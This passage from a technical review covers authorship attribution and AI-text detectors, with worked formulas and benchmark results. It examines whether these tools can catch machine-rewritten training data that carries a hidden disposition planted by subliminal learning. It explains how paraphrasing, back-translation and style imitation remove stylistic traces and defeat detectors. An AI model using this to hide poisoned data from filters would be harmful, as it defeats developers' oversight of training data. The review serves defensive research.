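Δ(D, A) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(D) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. Here is an invented example with three words, two candidates and one disputed text. The figures show how often each word appears per 1,000 words.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Author A | Author B | Disputed text |
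|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 62 | 69 |
| to | 30 | 4 | 32 | 28 | 29 |
| upon | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Standardising the frequencies gives these scores and gaps:

| Word | z for A | z for B | z for disputed text | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| to | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| upon | 2.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
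| **Average (Delta)** | | | | **1.15** | **0.38** |

By Delta, author B is the better match. Without the standardisation, the average gap would be 2.2 uses for A and 2.7 for B, so A would look closer. The word "the" is so common that its ordinary variation would outweigh the large relative difference in "upon".

Real studies use far more words, typically between 100 and 1,000. Researchers have proposed variants such as Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between two lists of scores and often works better than the original.

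### Verification against impostors

Delta always produces a closest candidate, even if the true author isn't on the list. Authorship verification avoids this by testing only whether two texts share an author. The simplest approach is to accept a match if Delta is below some threshold, but a threshold that works for long novels will be wrong for short emails.

The impostors method replaces the fixed threshold with repeated comparisons against other writers. Suppose an analyst has a disputed text, a sample of Ann's writing, and samples from 50 "impostors", people who certainly did not write the text. In each round, a program randomly picks half of the common words and ten of the impostors, then uses those words to check whether Ann's sample is closer to the disputed text than all ten impostors' samples are. If Ann's writing were no more similar to the text than the impostors' writing, her sample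 would be closest in about 9 rounds out of 100. If it is closest in 90, the similarity is unusual and doesn't depend on a few particular words.

The result depends on the choice of impostors. If Ann's sample and the disputed text are both about sailing and the impostors' texts are about cooking, the test may pick Ann even if she didn't write the disputed text. The impostors' texts need to resemble her sample in everything except authorship, just as matched clean text needs to resemble disposition-carrying text in everything except the disposition.

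### Learned style embeddings

Newer systems use a neural network instead of a hand-picked list of words. The network turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to give similar embeddings to documents by the same person.

Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained such a system on two documents from each of 197,559 authors. To stop it from matching topics, they chose each author's two least similar documents in content. For a document q and its partner p by the same author, the training loss is

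−log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, c)/τ) ].

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a scaling constant, and the sum runs over p and a set of documents by other people. The fraction is the true partner p's share of the total score. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as that share rises from 50% to 90%, so training pushes the partner's embedding closer and the others away.

In one test case, the system had to link instructions for a curtain tie-back to the same person's news report about earthquakes, while rejecting someone else's instructions for a rug. A standard embedding that captures meaning almost always failed at this. After a second model re-ranked the trained system's best 100 candidates, a document by the true author was in the top eight for 48.3% of queries in a pool from about 16,000 authors, and for 68.4% in a pool of shorter documents from about 2,600 authors.

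When Agarwal and colleagues trained the re-ranking model only against documents on the same topic as the query, it learned to reject anything on that topic. Its success rate on the larger pool fell to 34.8%, below the 42.1% that the system achieved without re-ranking. A classifier trained to distinguish disposition-carrying text from clean text may likewise learn some accidental difference between the two sets.

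### How much text attribution needs

Function-word rates become stable only when a text is long enough. Eder, in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), revised an earlier estimate that a sample should have at least 5,000 words. He took 100 English novels by 33 authors, removed one at a time, and drew 100 samples of random words from it at each of several increasing sizes. For each size, he counted how many samples the classifier assigned to the right author.

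Fewer than 2,000 words were enough to identify the author of many novels, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*. Others needed larger samples, and Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* was misattributed at every sample size. An analyst with an anonymous text can't know in advance which of these cases applies.

Eder suggests using the Simpson index to check whether the 100 samples agree. The index is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If all the samples point to one author, it is 1. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which is a reason not to trust the leading answer. This check would have helped with *Catriona*, where the answers were inconsistent as well as wrong.

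These are favourable conditions, because random words from all over a novel represent its author better than a continuous passage of the same length. The paraphrases in the dolphin experiment by Gisler and colleagues were single sentences, so an analyst would have to join well over a hundred of them to reach 2,000 words, and the result would apply to the batch, not any one paraphrase.

### How many candidates it can handle

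Attribution gets harder with more candidates, because more of them happen to write alike. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested classifiers on texts from 100,000 authors. The classifiers identified the right author in over 20% of cases, compared with 1 in 100,000 by chance, and the right author was among their top 20 guesses in about 35%. When they could leave doubtful cases unanswered, over 80% of their answers were correct, but they made only about half as many correct identifications.

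Language models have since improved on this greatly, at least for authors they know. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) found that the best models could name the reviewer behind about half of 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. The models needed only one text and a simple prompt, with no writing samples from the candidates. They did better with authors whose names they knew, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, a journalist reports something similar about Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised unpublished drafts and even writing from high school.

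These models can use anything in a text, including its subject and opinions, so their success doesn't show that style alone identifies an author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) explicitly used content in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, then gave a language model with web search summaries of the profiles, which included facts about the users' careers and interests. The model identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

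A faithful paraphrase keeps the content of its source, so any clues in the content that identify the original author survive. Those clues contain no information about the paraphrasing model's preferences, including any hidden dispositions.

### Changes of genre and topic

People write differently in different settings. Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *CROSSNEWS*, using 500 journalists who had published both news articles and posts on Twitter (now X). Each method had 30 known documents per journalist and had to identify who wrote new ones. The table gives the percentage of new documents each method attributed correctly. Guessing would get 0.2% right.

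| Known text → new text | Word and letter sequences | LUAR (a learned style embedding) | SELMA (a prompted language-model embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles → articles | 61.4 | 28.3 | 56.9 |
| Tweets → tweets | 24.4 | 19.0 | 33.3 |
| Articles → tweets | 8.1 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| Tweets → articles | 3.5 | 8.3 | 20.1 |

The simplest method performed best within articles but far worse across genres. In a related verification test, the features it relied on included "said" and "trump" for articles and "#" and "@" for tweets. This helps explain the drop, because such features help tell journalists apart within one genre but are of little use in the other.

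When Ma and colleagues restricted the articles to global politics, attribution with word and letter sequences became 20 points more accurate, since the remaining differences in vocabulary had more to do with the author. But verification accuracy fell by 6 points for articles and by 17 points, to near chance, for tweets. With only two texts to compare, the program tended to classify texts on the same topic as the work of the same author.

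*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) found that varied training data makes authorship verification more robust. The study used over 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan fiction site, where the same people post stories, reviews and forum posts. It reports F1 scores, which count both missed matches and false matches; 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A fine-tuned Gemma model scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews if it had trained on reviews, but about 0.2 less if it had trained on stories or forum posts. A version trained on a mixture of genres scored 0.77 when comparing a review with a forum post, almost as high as the best score for two forum posts (0.78).

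They also checked which of over 4,000 stylistic features stay stable across genres. 80% of the features varied less between genres by the same author than between authors. But the most stable features for one pair of genres often weren't the most stable for another, so no single list of words is likely to work for every genre. A large training set mixes many more genres than these studies did.

### Changes over time

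A writer's style also drifts over time. Kiefer and colleagues' best model had an F1 score of 0.90 on reviews written less than a year apart, but 0.69 on reviews written nine to ten years apart. The drop was smaller for forum posts, from 0.76 to 0.68. Much of the decline came soon after the first year.

The researchers then looked for an effect of AI writing tools by comparing texts from 2023–2025 with texts from three earlier periods. They found no consistent effect, and reviews from the AI period were the easiest to verify. But nobody had recorded which authors used AI, and perhaps few did. The result shows that verification still works on recent posts from this site, but not how well it works on text that a model has rewritten.

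### What forensic linguists can present as evidence

Investigators have used authorship analysis in criminal cases, including that of the Unabomber, who mailed bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1995. In such cases a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer, so it isn't enough to rank candidates by how well they match.

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that a probabilistic view of authorship fits the reasoning that forensic work requires. The standard way to express this is a likelihood ratio:

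LR = Pr(evidence | same author) / Pr(evidence | different authors)

Suppose a similarity score at least as high as the one in question occurs in 60% of same-author pairs and 3% of different-author pairs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If ten people could have written the text and all were equally likely at first, the probability that the suspect wrote it rises from 10% to 69%. With 1,000 such people, it rises only to about 2%. The linguist can estimate the ratio, but the number of plausible authors depends on the other evidence in the case. For this reason, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended in 2015 that experts in all fields report likelihood ratios.

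Courts don't generally require a particular error rate. The main precedent in US federal courts is Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, decided in 1993. In it, the Supreme Court told judges to consider a method's known or potential error rate, whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, whether there are standards for its use, and whether it is accepted in its field. The Court set no maximum error rate.

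An error rate also has to be measured under conditions similar to the case it is applied to. A method that is right 90% of the time on reviews from the same year may do much worse when comparing a ransom note with a ten-year-old letter. Kiefer and colleagues advise against treating such systems' output as definitive evidence, and suggest that verification is reliable only for texts written fairly close together in time.

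A developer filtering training data can tolerate more mistakes than a court can, but faces the same problem of false alarms when few documents are bad.

### Deliberate changes of style

Authorship attribution relies on writers not trying to hide their identity. In 2012 Brennan and colleagues reported that untrained people could reduce a classifier's accuracy to about chance by disguising their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) got similar results from the original data in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, then repeated the experiment with new writers and a better design.

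Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing and then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned people to write normally, to hide their style in any way they liked, or to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They also put the normal essays through Google Translate into another language and back. The classifier used about 550 features, including 403 function words and common letter sequences. These are its results with ten candidates, where guessing gives 10%:

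| Essay | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% |
| Translated through German and Japanese | 28.9% |
| Translated through German | 26.5% |
| Translated through Japanese | 23.6% |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Free disguise | 14.0% |

Disguising one's style makes attribution harder, but the original study overstated the effect. It had no group that wrote normally on the assigned topic. It compared the classifier's accuracy on the disguised essays with its accuracy on the participants' earlier writing, which was easier to attribute because one person's samples often shared a subject. On that earlier writing, the classifier was 82.1% accurate with 40 candidates. In the new experiment, it correctly identified who wrote only 30.2% of the undisguised essays with 20 candidates. The groups were small (21 people wrote normally, 27 disguised their style however they chose, and 17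 imitated McCarthy), so the exact figures are uncertain.

The translation test is the closest to a machine paraphrase. Google Translate cut attribution accuracy by 8 to 13 points while mostly keeping the meaning, even though it was not instructed to hide the author. Some clues survived, such as one writer's misspelling "optomistic", which came back from German unchanged. Modern language models would probably correct it.

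### What a machine rewrite does to an author's style

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested current models directly. He took 300 personal stories, with an average length of 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times. One request was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was simply to rewrite it, and the third was to improve it while preserving the author's voice. This produced 2,700 rewrites.

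He compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 style markers. The table shows the average change across the three models when they were asked to improve the story.

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of the text made up of its 50 most common words | −11.5% |
| Function words | −8.4% |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once (Honoré's R) | +32.7% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +52.7% |
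| Repetition of vocabulary (Yule's K) | −19.9% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Variety of three-letter sequences | +3.2% |
| Sentence length | +7.1% |
| Commas | +66.6% |
| Dashes | +325.7% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Contractions | −31.4% |

Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models' rewrites, although the models come from different companies. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The average change in a marker was 0.60 standard deviations in GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.29 in Claude's and 1.45 in Gemini's.

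The wording of the request mattered less than one might expect. "Rewrite" had about the same effect as "improve". Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, but this instruction was much better at limiting additions, such as emotion words, than at protecting function words and first-person pronouns. Delta and many other attribution methods depend most on function words.

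The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. Across 58 stylistic features, Claude reduced the variation between stories in 45 (78%), with a median reduction of 26%. GPT-5.4 reduced it in 60% of the features and Gemini in 74%. Attribution depends on differences between authors, and this compression removes some of them. If a model instead moved every text by the same amount, the texts would keep their positions relative to each other, and an analyst who knew the shift could undo it.

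Van Nuenen tested how much of the original style remained by trying to match each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals. He used measures of letter sequences and word length, then repeated the test with Burrows's Delta. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time.

| Rewriting model | Matched by letter sequences and word length | Matched by Delta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 15.7% |
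| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 0.3% |

So the stylistic link to the source nearly disappeared for two of the models and became weak for the third. These figures are not general attribution rates, because each "author" had only one text, far shorter than Eder found necessary, and the letter-sequence test reduced each text to a few summary numbers. Some rewrites might still be attributable with several long samples per author.

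The rewrites preserved meaning much better. On a measure of similarity in meaning, random pairs of texts scored 0.22, while GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.90 against their sources, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84. A program that compared meaning could probably match most rewrites to their sources easily. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that AI rewriting only partly protects authors from identification by the strongest models, and this similarity in meaning may be one reason.

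### Why a lost style reveals little about a disposition

If the style of an article under a known journalist's name doesn't match that journalist's other work, a machine may have rewritten it. But a gap of ten years, a change of genre or an uncredited editor can also cause a mismatch, so the analyst has to rule these out. For most documents on the web, the analyst also has no reliable samples from the supposed author.

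Even if the analyst can show that a model rewrote the article, the reason for the rewrite remains unknown. People use models to correct grammar, simplify a text or prepare training data. The models in van Nuenen's study received ordinary requests and still removed most of the measurable style. A developer who discarded every document that had lost its style would therefore discard many harmlessly edited ones, and would still miss human-written documents that someone had selected to instil a disposition.

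The made-up figures from the Delta example show how the method can fail to distinguish a neutral teacher's rewrite from a dolphin-loving teacher's. Suppose both teachers rewrite a long text by author A, and both versions use "the" 55 times, "to" 27 times and "upon" 0 times per 1,000 words. Each version has a Delta of about 1.9 from author A, a large distance, but the Delta between the two versions is zero. Swapping "significantly" for "dramatically" doesn't affect either Delta, because neither word is on the list. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the rewrites had no human style to remove, since Claude had written the original sentences.

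Both teachers are the same model, with and without the disposition, so an analyst using authorship attribution would have to treat them as two authors and have known samples from each. Their writing probably differs much less than the writing of two people.

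## Detectors of AI-written text and the effect of paraphrasing

Authorship attribution requires writing samples from every candidate, whereas an AI-text detector requires only the document itself. This matters because a developer who downloads a dataset rarely has samples from the model that wrote it. If detectors were reliable, a developer could remove all machine-written text, including any rewrites that carry a hidden disposition. How well detectors work depends on their design, and even more on whether the model wrote the text from scratch or reworded a person's writing.

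### Scores based on probability

Language models mostly choose tokens to which they assign a high probability. The simplest detector exploits this by running a text through a language model and averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens:

L(x) = (1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A high value suggests machine text. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text; *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) used Llama-3-8B to score text from any source.

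In an invented example, the scoring model gives the four tokens of one text probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and the average of their natural logarithms is −0.83. The writer of a second text made two unusual choices, so its probabilities are 0.5, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.02, and the average is −2.03. With a threshold of −1.5, the detector would classify the first text as machine-written and the second as human.

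DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model replaces a few short passages to produce each altered version x̃, and the score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

If a model wrote the text, its words were likely choices, so most replacements make the text less probable, whereas replacing a person's words can just as easily make the text more probable. Machine text tends to lie near a peak of the probability function, where the function curves downwards, and d measures that curvature. If altered versions of the first text in the example average −1.30 per token and those of the second average −2.08, the scores are 0.47 and 0.05. Fast-DetectGPT saves computation by drawing alternative tokens from a model's predictions at each position instead of rewriting the text many times.

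Subject matter can mislead the log-likelihood score. A story about a dolphin that repairs clocks contains improbable words even if a model wrote it. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this with two related models:

B(x) = [−Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)] / [−Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)]

The numerator measures how surprising the text is to the first model. The denominator measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second model, across every token v that could have come next, and is large when the context leaves many options open. A low ratio means that the text is less surprising than expected from its context, which suggests that a machine wrote it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used the open model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version as the two models.

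Suppose a machine-written story about dolphins has an average surprise of 2.4 and a denominator of 3.0 per token, while a human-written recipe has 2.2 and 2.1. Log-likelihood alone would make the recipe look more machine-like, because its words are more predictable. The ratio is 0.80 for the story and 1.05 for the recipe, so the lower ratio correctly identifies the story as more machine-like.

These methods did well on the models of their time, but the scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that on an older English benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ChatGPT's text but only 0.55 on text from another model, BLOOMz. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on newer models and eight languages. Binoculars had an F1 score of 76% and Fast-DetectGPT 54%, while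 the best two trained classifiers scored almost 100% on text like their training data.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples of both. Its developer adjusts a neural network until the output is close to 1 for machine text and close to 0 for human text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses such a network, trained on human text and the output of several models.

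If the human training examples are newspaper articles and the machine examples are chatbot answers, the network may learn to distinguish journalism from advice. Pangram, another commercial detector, trains on human texts and "synthetic mirrors", machine texts that closely match them. For instance, the mirror of a person's café review could be a model's review of a similar café at the same length. Pangram's developers also search for examples that are hard to classify and add them to the training data.

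The network outputs a number, so someone has to choose a threshold. Perrone and Romano set theirs to flag 1% of human texts. They had 600 human texts from each source, so only six could score above the threshold, and a few odd documents could shift it. A threshold set on news articles may also flag far more than 1% of student essays.

The best classifiers seem to recognise a particular writing style more than machine origin itself. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had chat-tuned models and their base versions, which had only been pretrained, continue the same human-written openings. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat-tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The teachers in most subliminal learning experiments are chat-tuned, so their text should usually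 have this style.

A classifier can also work with a short list of stylistic measurements. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used 14, including sentence length and punctuation, on about 45,000 texts from people and eight models. A simple weighted sum of the 14 measurements separated human from machine text with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, but only 79% for the largest GPT-oss model. The two most dependable signs of machine text were a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy, which means more even word use.

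### Current accuracy on ordinary text

Companies that sell detectors advertise almost perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists some of their claims, such as 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% on a mixed test set for GPTZero.

Detectors have also done well in independent checks on unedited text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and a set of new machine texts. The sample is small, however, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 human texts.

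*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering over 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. One of its authors works for the developer of Pangram, one of the detectors tested. Pangram 4.1 detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model given a simple prompt and no special training. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. General-purpose models have improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample that also included machine-edited text, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

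Detectors agree less on real publications, where the true authorship is unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero's labels with those of an older version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The labels differed on 118 articles, and for 108 of these Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. At least one detector was wrong about each of the 118, unless the article was partly human and partly machine-written.

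Both products have a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than the "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and few received the "AI" label. Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold, and counting "mixed" labels greatly increased Pangram's. Rewritten text may well receive the "mixed" label, so the very low advertised false positive rates don't necessarily apply to it.

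### When a model rewrites human text

Perrone and Romano built the ARB benchmark to test rewriting directly. They collected 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words from news, stories and web pages. For each text, four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own new text. When rewriting, the models were instructed to keep all facts and the approximate length while changing the wording where possible.

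The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that five detectors caught when they flagged 1% of human texts.

| Detector | Written from scratch | Rewritten from human text | Rewritten from the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 15.1 | 83.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 78.3 |
| RADAR (trained to withstand paraphrasing) | 66.8 | 12.2 | 64.6 |
| RoBERTa-Defense (older trained classifier) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
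| BERT-Defense (older trained classifier) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The three detectors that worked on ordinary machine text missed most rewrites of human text. Fast-DetectGPT caught fewer than a third of them at this threshold, even though its AUROC on them was 0.87.

A model's rewrite of its own text remained easy to detect, so rewriting alone does not explain the loss. The loss may occur because the names, facts and order of ideas come from the human source, and a scoring model still assigns them low probability after the wording changes. But the models also changed human text more than their own (a normalised edit distance of 0.60, compared with 0.35), and Perrone and Romano could not separate the effect of this difference from that of the text's origin.

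The strongest general-purpose models do much better than the detectors in the table. Desai and colleagues measured detection across datasets that included ARB. Claude Fable 5.2 detected machine prose in 81% of all the texts in which a model had written, reworded or polished a person's ideas. Five other leading commercial models detected it in 77–81%, and the trained detector ProseLens in 48%. Some misses are understandable, because one dataset includes edits that changed a median of only 2% of the words.

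Claude Opus 5.5 may be less accurate on texts with old source material. It sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it argued this about machine prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 80% overall on such texts. The dates themselves probably did not cause the errors, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered almost none of its answers. It may have used the dates to justify a judgement it had reached on other grounds.

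Which column of the table applies to hidden dispositions depends on the source text. The original sentences in the dolphin experiment were machine-written, so the last column is the closest match, although a different model paraphrased them. The middle column would apply if someone's model rewrote ordinary web articles. The dolphin sentences were also far shorter than any text in ARB, and short texts are harder to classify. The best detector in DetectRL-X separated human, machine-edited and machine-written text with an F1 score of 66% on 64-token passages and 97% on 512-token passages.

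### Grading the amount of editing

Machine editing leaves different traces from machine writing, not just fainter ones. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human texts with 31 different instructions, producing over 273,000 usable versions. Machine-written text had much more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human text, while edited text had only slightly more varied vocabulary than its source and lower entropy. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the share of words that carry content. A fall in function words like the one van Nuenen measured would raise this share.

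A detector built only on machine-written examples would rely partly on the wrong signs when applied to edited text. The 14 stylistic measurements distinguished edited text from machine-written text fairly well, but were much worse at distinguishing it from human text. Neural networks trained to detect editing were better at distinguishing edited text from human text than from machine-written text. Combining the two methods improved results on both tasks.

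Newer detectors estimate how much a text has been edited. EditLens gives a whole text one score, while Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, score each word. For training, they aligned human texts with machine-edited versions and labelled every word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted. A substituted word has an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how far its meaning in context is from that of the word it replaced, and an inserted word has 1. After training, the detector needs only the edited text.

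The overall score is

S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words that the model edited and M is their average intensity. If a model lightly rewords 60% of a text at an average intensity of 0.3, S is 0.18. If it rewrites 20% heavily, at 0.9, S is also 0.18, but the word scores show the difference.

MixDetect identified edited words with an AUROC of 0.885. Its overall scores correlated at 0.91 with EditLens's. They fell when people revised machine text and barely changed when people edited other people's writing. On a separate dataset in which a model polished texts to different requested degrees, MixDetect's scores correlated at 0.58 with the requested degree, compared with 0.47 for EditLens. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that a classifier can also estimate the degree of editing from a language model's internal activity.

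These detectors are much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. In DetectRL-X, the best classifier scored 97% at sorting familiar kinds of text into human, machine-edited and machine-written. It scored 79% on subject areas it had not trained on and 76% on new languages. Binoculars scored 44% even on familiar data.

Polished human writing is another source of error. *Style as a Confound* (2026) measured how detector scores changed after professional editing of academic papers. As the editing became more extensive, one detector, MAGE, scored the text as more human, while detectors based on entropy and word rank scored it as more machine-like. Whether an edited paper is flagged as machine-written could therefore depend on which detector is used.

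### Losses from paraphrasing and back-translation

DetectRL-X also measured how paraphrasing affects detectors that only have to tell human from machine text. The F1 scores below are percentages, averaged over eight languages and rounded.

| Detector | Original text | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 100 | 77 |
| mDeBERTa (trained classifier) | 100 | 73 |
| GECScore (based on grammar correction) | 83 | 38 |
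| Binoculars | 76 | 53 |
| Log-likelihood | 67 | 33 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54 | 43 |

The trained classifiers still scored highest on paraphrased text, but their scores fell by about a quarter. When Wu and colleagues limited false positives to 1%, both classifiers scored 64% on this text and Binoculars scored 41%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 33%, only 8 points below Binoculars.

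Back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) weakened detection less than the other kinds of paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues report this result only as an average over four detectors, whose F1 score was 58% after back-translation and 39% after the most damaging kind of paraphrase. The same four averaged 82% on unaltered text when they only had to separate human from machine writing.

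The losses in DetectRL-X are larger than in ARB, where rewriting a model's own text lowered the good detectors' scores by 2 to 13 points. ARB used only English and had each model paraphrase itself, so the result still had that model's style. DetectRL-X used other paraphrasing programs and several languages. How much a paraphrase hurts detection therefore depends on which program produced it, and a single figure for "robustness to paraphrasing" is hard to interpret without knowing the program.

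### Undoing a paraphrase

One countermeasure tries to recover the original wording before running the detector. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, do this in three steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the text is a machine paraphrase.
2. If it is, a second model "translates" it back into an estimate of the original. The researchers trained this model on texts paired with their paraphrases. It produces several candidates, and the system keeps the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase.
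3. An ordinary detector scores the result.

This works because paraphrasing models have consistent habits, which the second model can learn to reverse.

The method raised the AUROC by an average of 22% in relative terms across seven detectors and three kinds of text. The average AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.82. Binoculars improved from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit comments, but an older OpenAI detector fell slightly on scientific abstracts, from 0.81 to 0.77.

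The test counts a machine paraphrase of human text as human, on the grounds that a person who uses a model as a writing assistant is still the author. This is the wrong goal for finding machine rewrites of human text, because successful inversion would lead the test to classify them as human. The first step is more useful here because it tests for machine paraphrasing whether a human or a machine wrote the original. Its F1 score was 0.94 on Reddit comments, 0.72 on film reviews and 0.67 on scientific abstracts.

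### When imitation reverses the signal

A detector can also become worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues compared how well detectors worked on ordinary machine text and on text in which models imitated the style of particular bloggers or of seven famous authors, including Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

| Detector | ChatGPT, ordinary text | GPT-4o imitating bloggers | Qwen3-4B imitating famous authors |
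|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

An AUROC of 0.09 for log-likelihood means that the scoring model assigned the real passage a higher probability than the imitation in 91% of comparisons. Usually the imitation gets the higher probability. A likely reason for the reversal is that famous books appear many times in training data, so language models assign their text unusually high probability.

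Gao and colleagues explain the reversals more generally. They represented each text by the internal activity of a small language model, GPT-2, and calculated the difference between machine and human text, once for ordinary text (v_G) and once for imitations (v_S). They then searched for the direction w that made the product (w·v_G)(w·v_S) as negative as possible. If machine text scores 2 points higher than human text along this direction in ordinary writing but 3 points lower in imitations, the product is −6. A detector that relies on this direction will be right about ordinary text and wrong about imitations. How much each detector relied on it predicted the change in the detector's performance, with a correlation above 0.85.

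Reversing the scores would fix the detector only if the analyst knew which documents were imitations. In a mixed dataset, a document with a low score could have been written by either a person or a machine.

### Identifying the model

Some detectors are designed to identify which model wrote a text. This could be useful because number lists usually pass on a disposition only between models built on the same base model. A developer who learned that a Qwen model had written a dataset could avoid training another Qwen model on it.

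Identifying which model wrote a text works well in a closed set, where every possible source is on a list. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents, and classifiers identified the right model for 86% of the summaries. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, trained a small model to recognise the source of short political analyses, and it had an F1 score of 0.98 on unseen statements. The test's "unknown" category consisted of text from two models whose output was also in the training data, so the set was closed in practice.

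In an open-set test, the real source may be missing from the list of candidates, and the classifier has to detect this and decline to answer. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, generated books averaging 49,000 words with ten models. A classifier based on n-grams scored 0.96 when it had trained on all the models in the test, but only 0.28 on text from a model left out of its training. The best method in the open-set test, which tracks how a small language model's uncertainty changes from token to token, scored 0.58 even with whole books as input.

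Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, but for only 35% of texts from eight other companies. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

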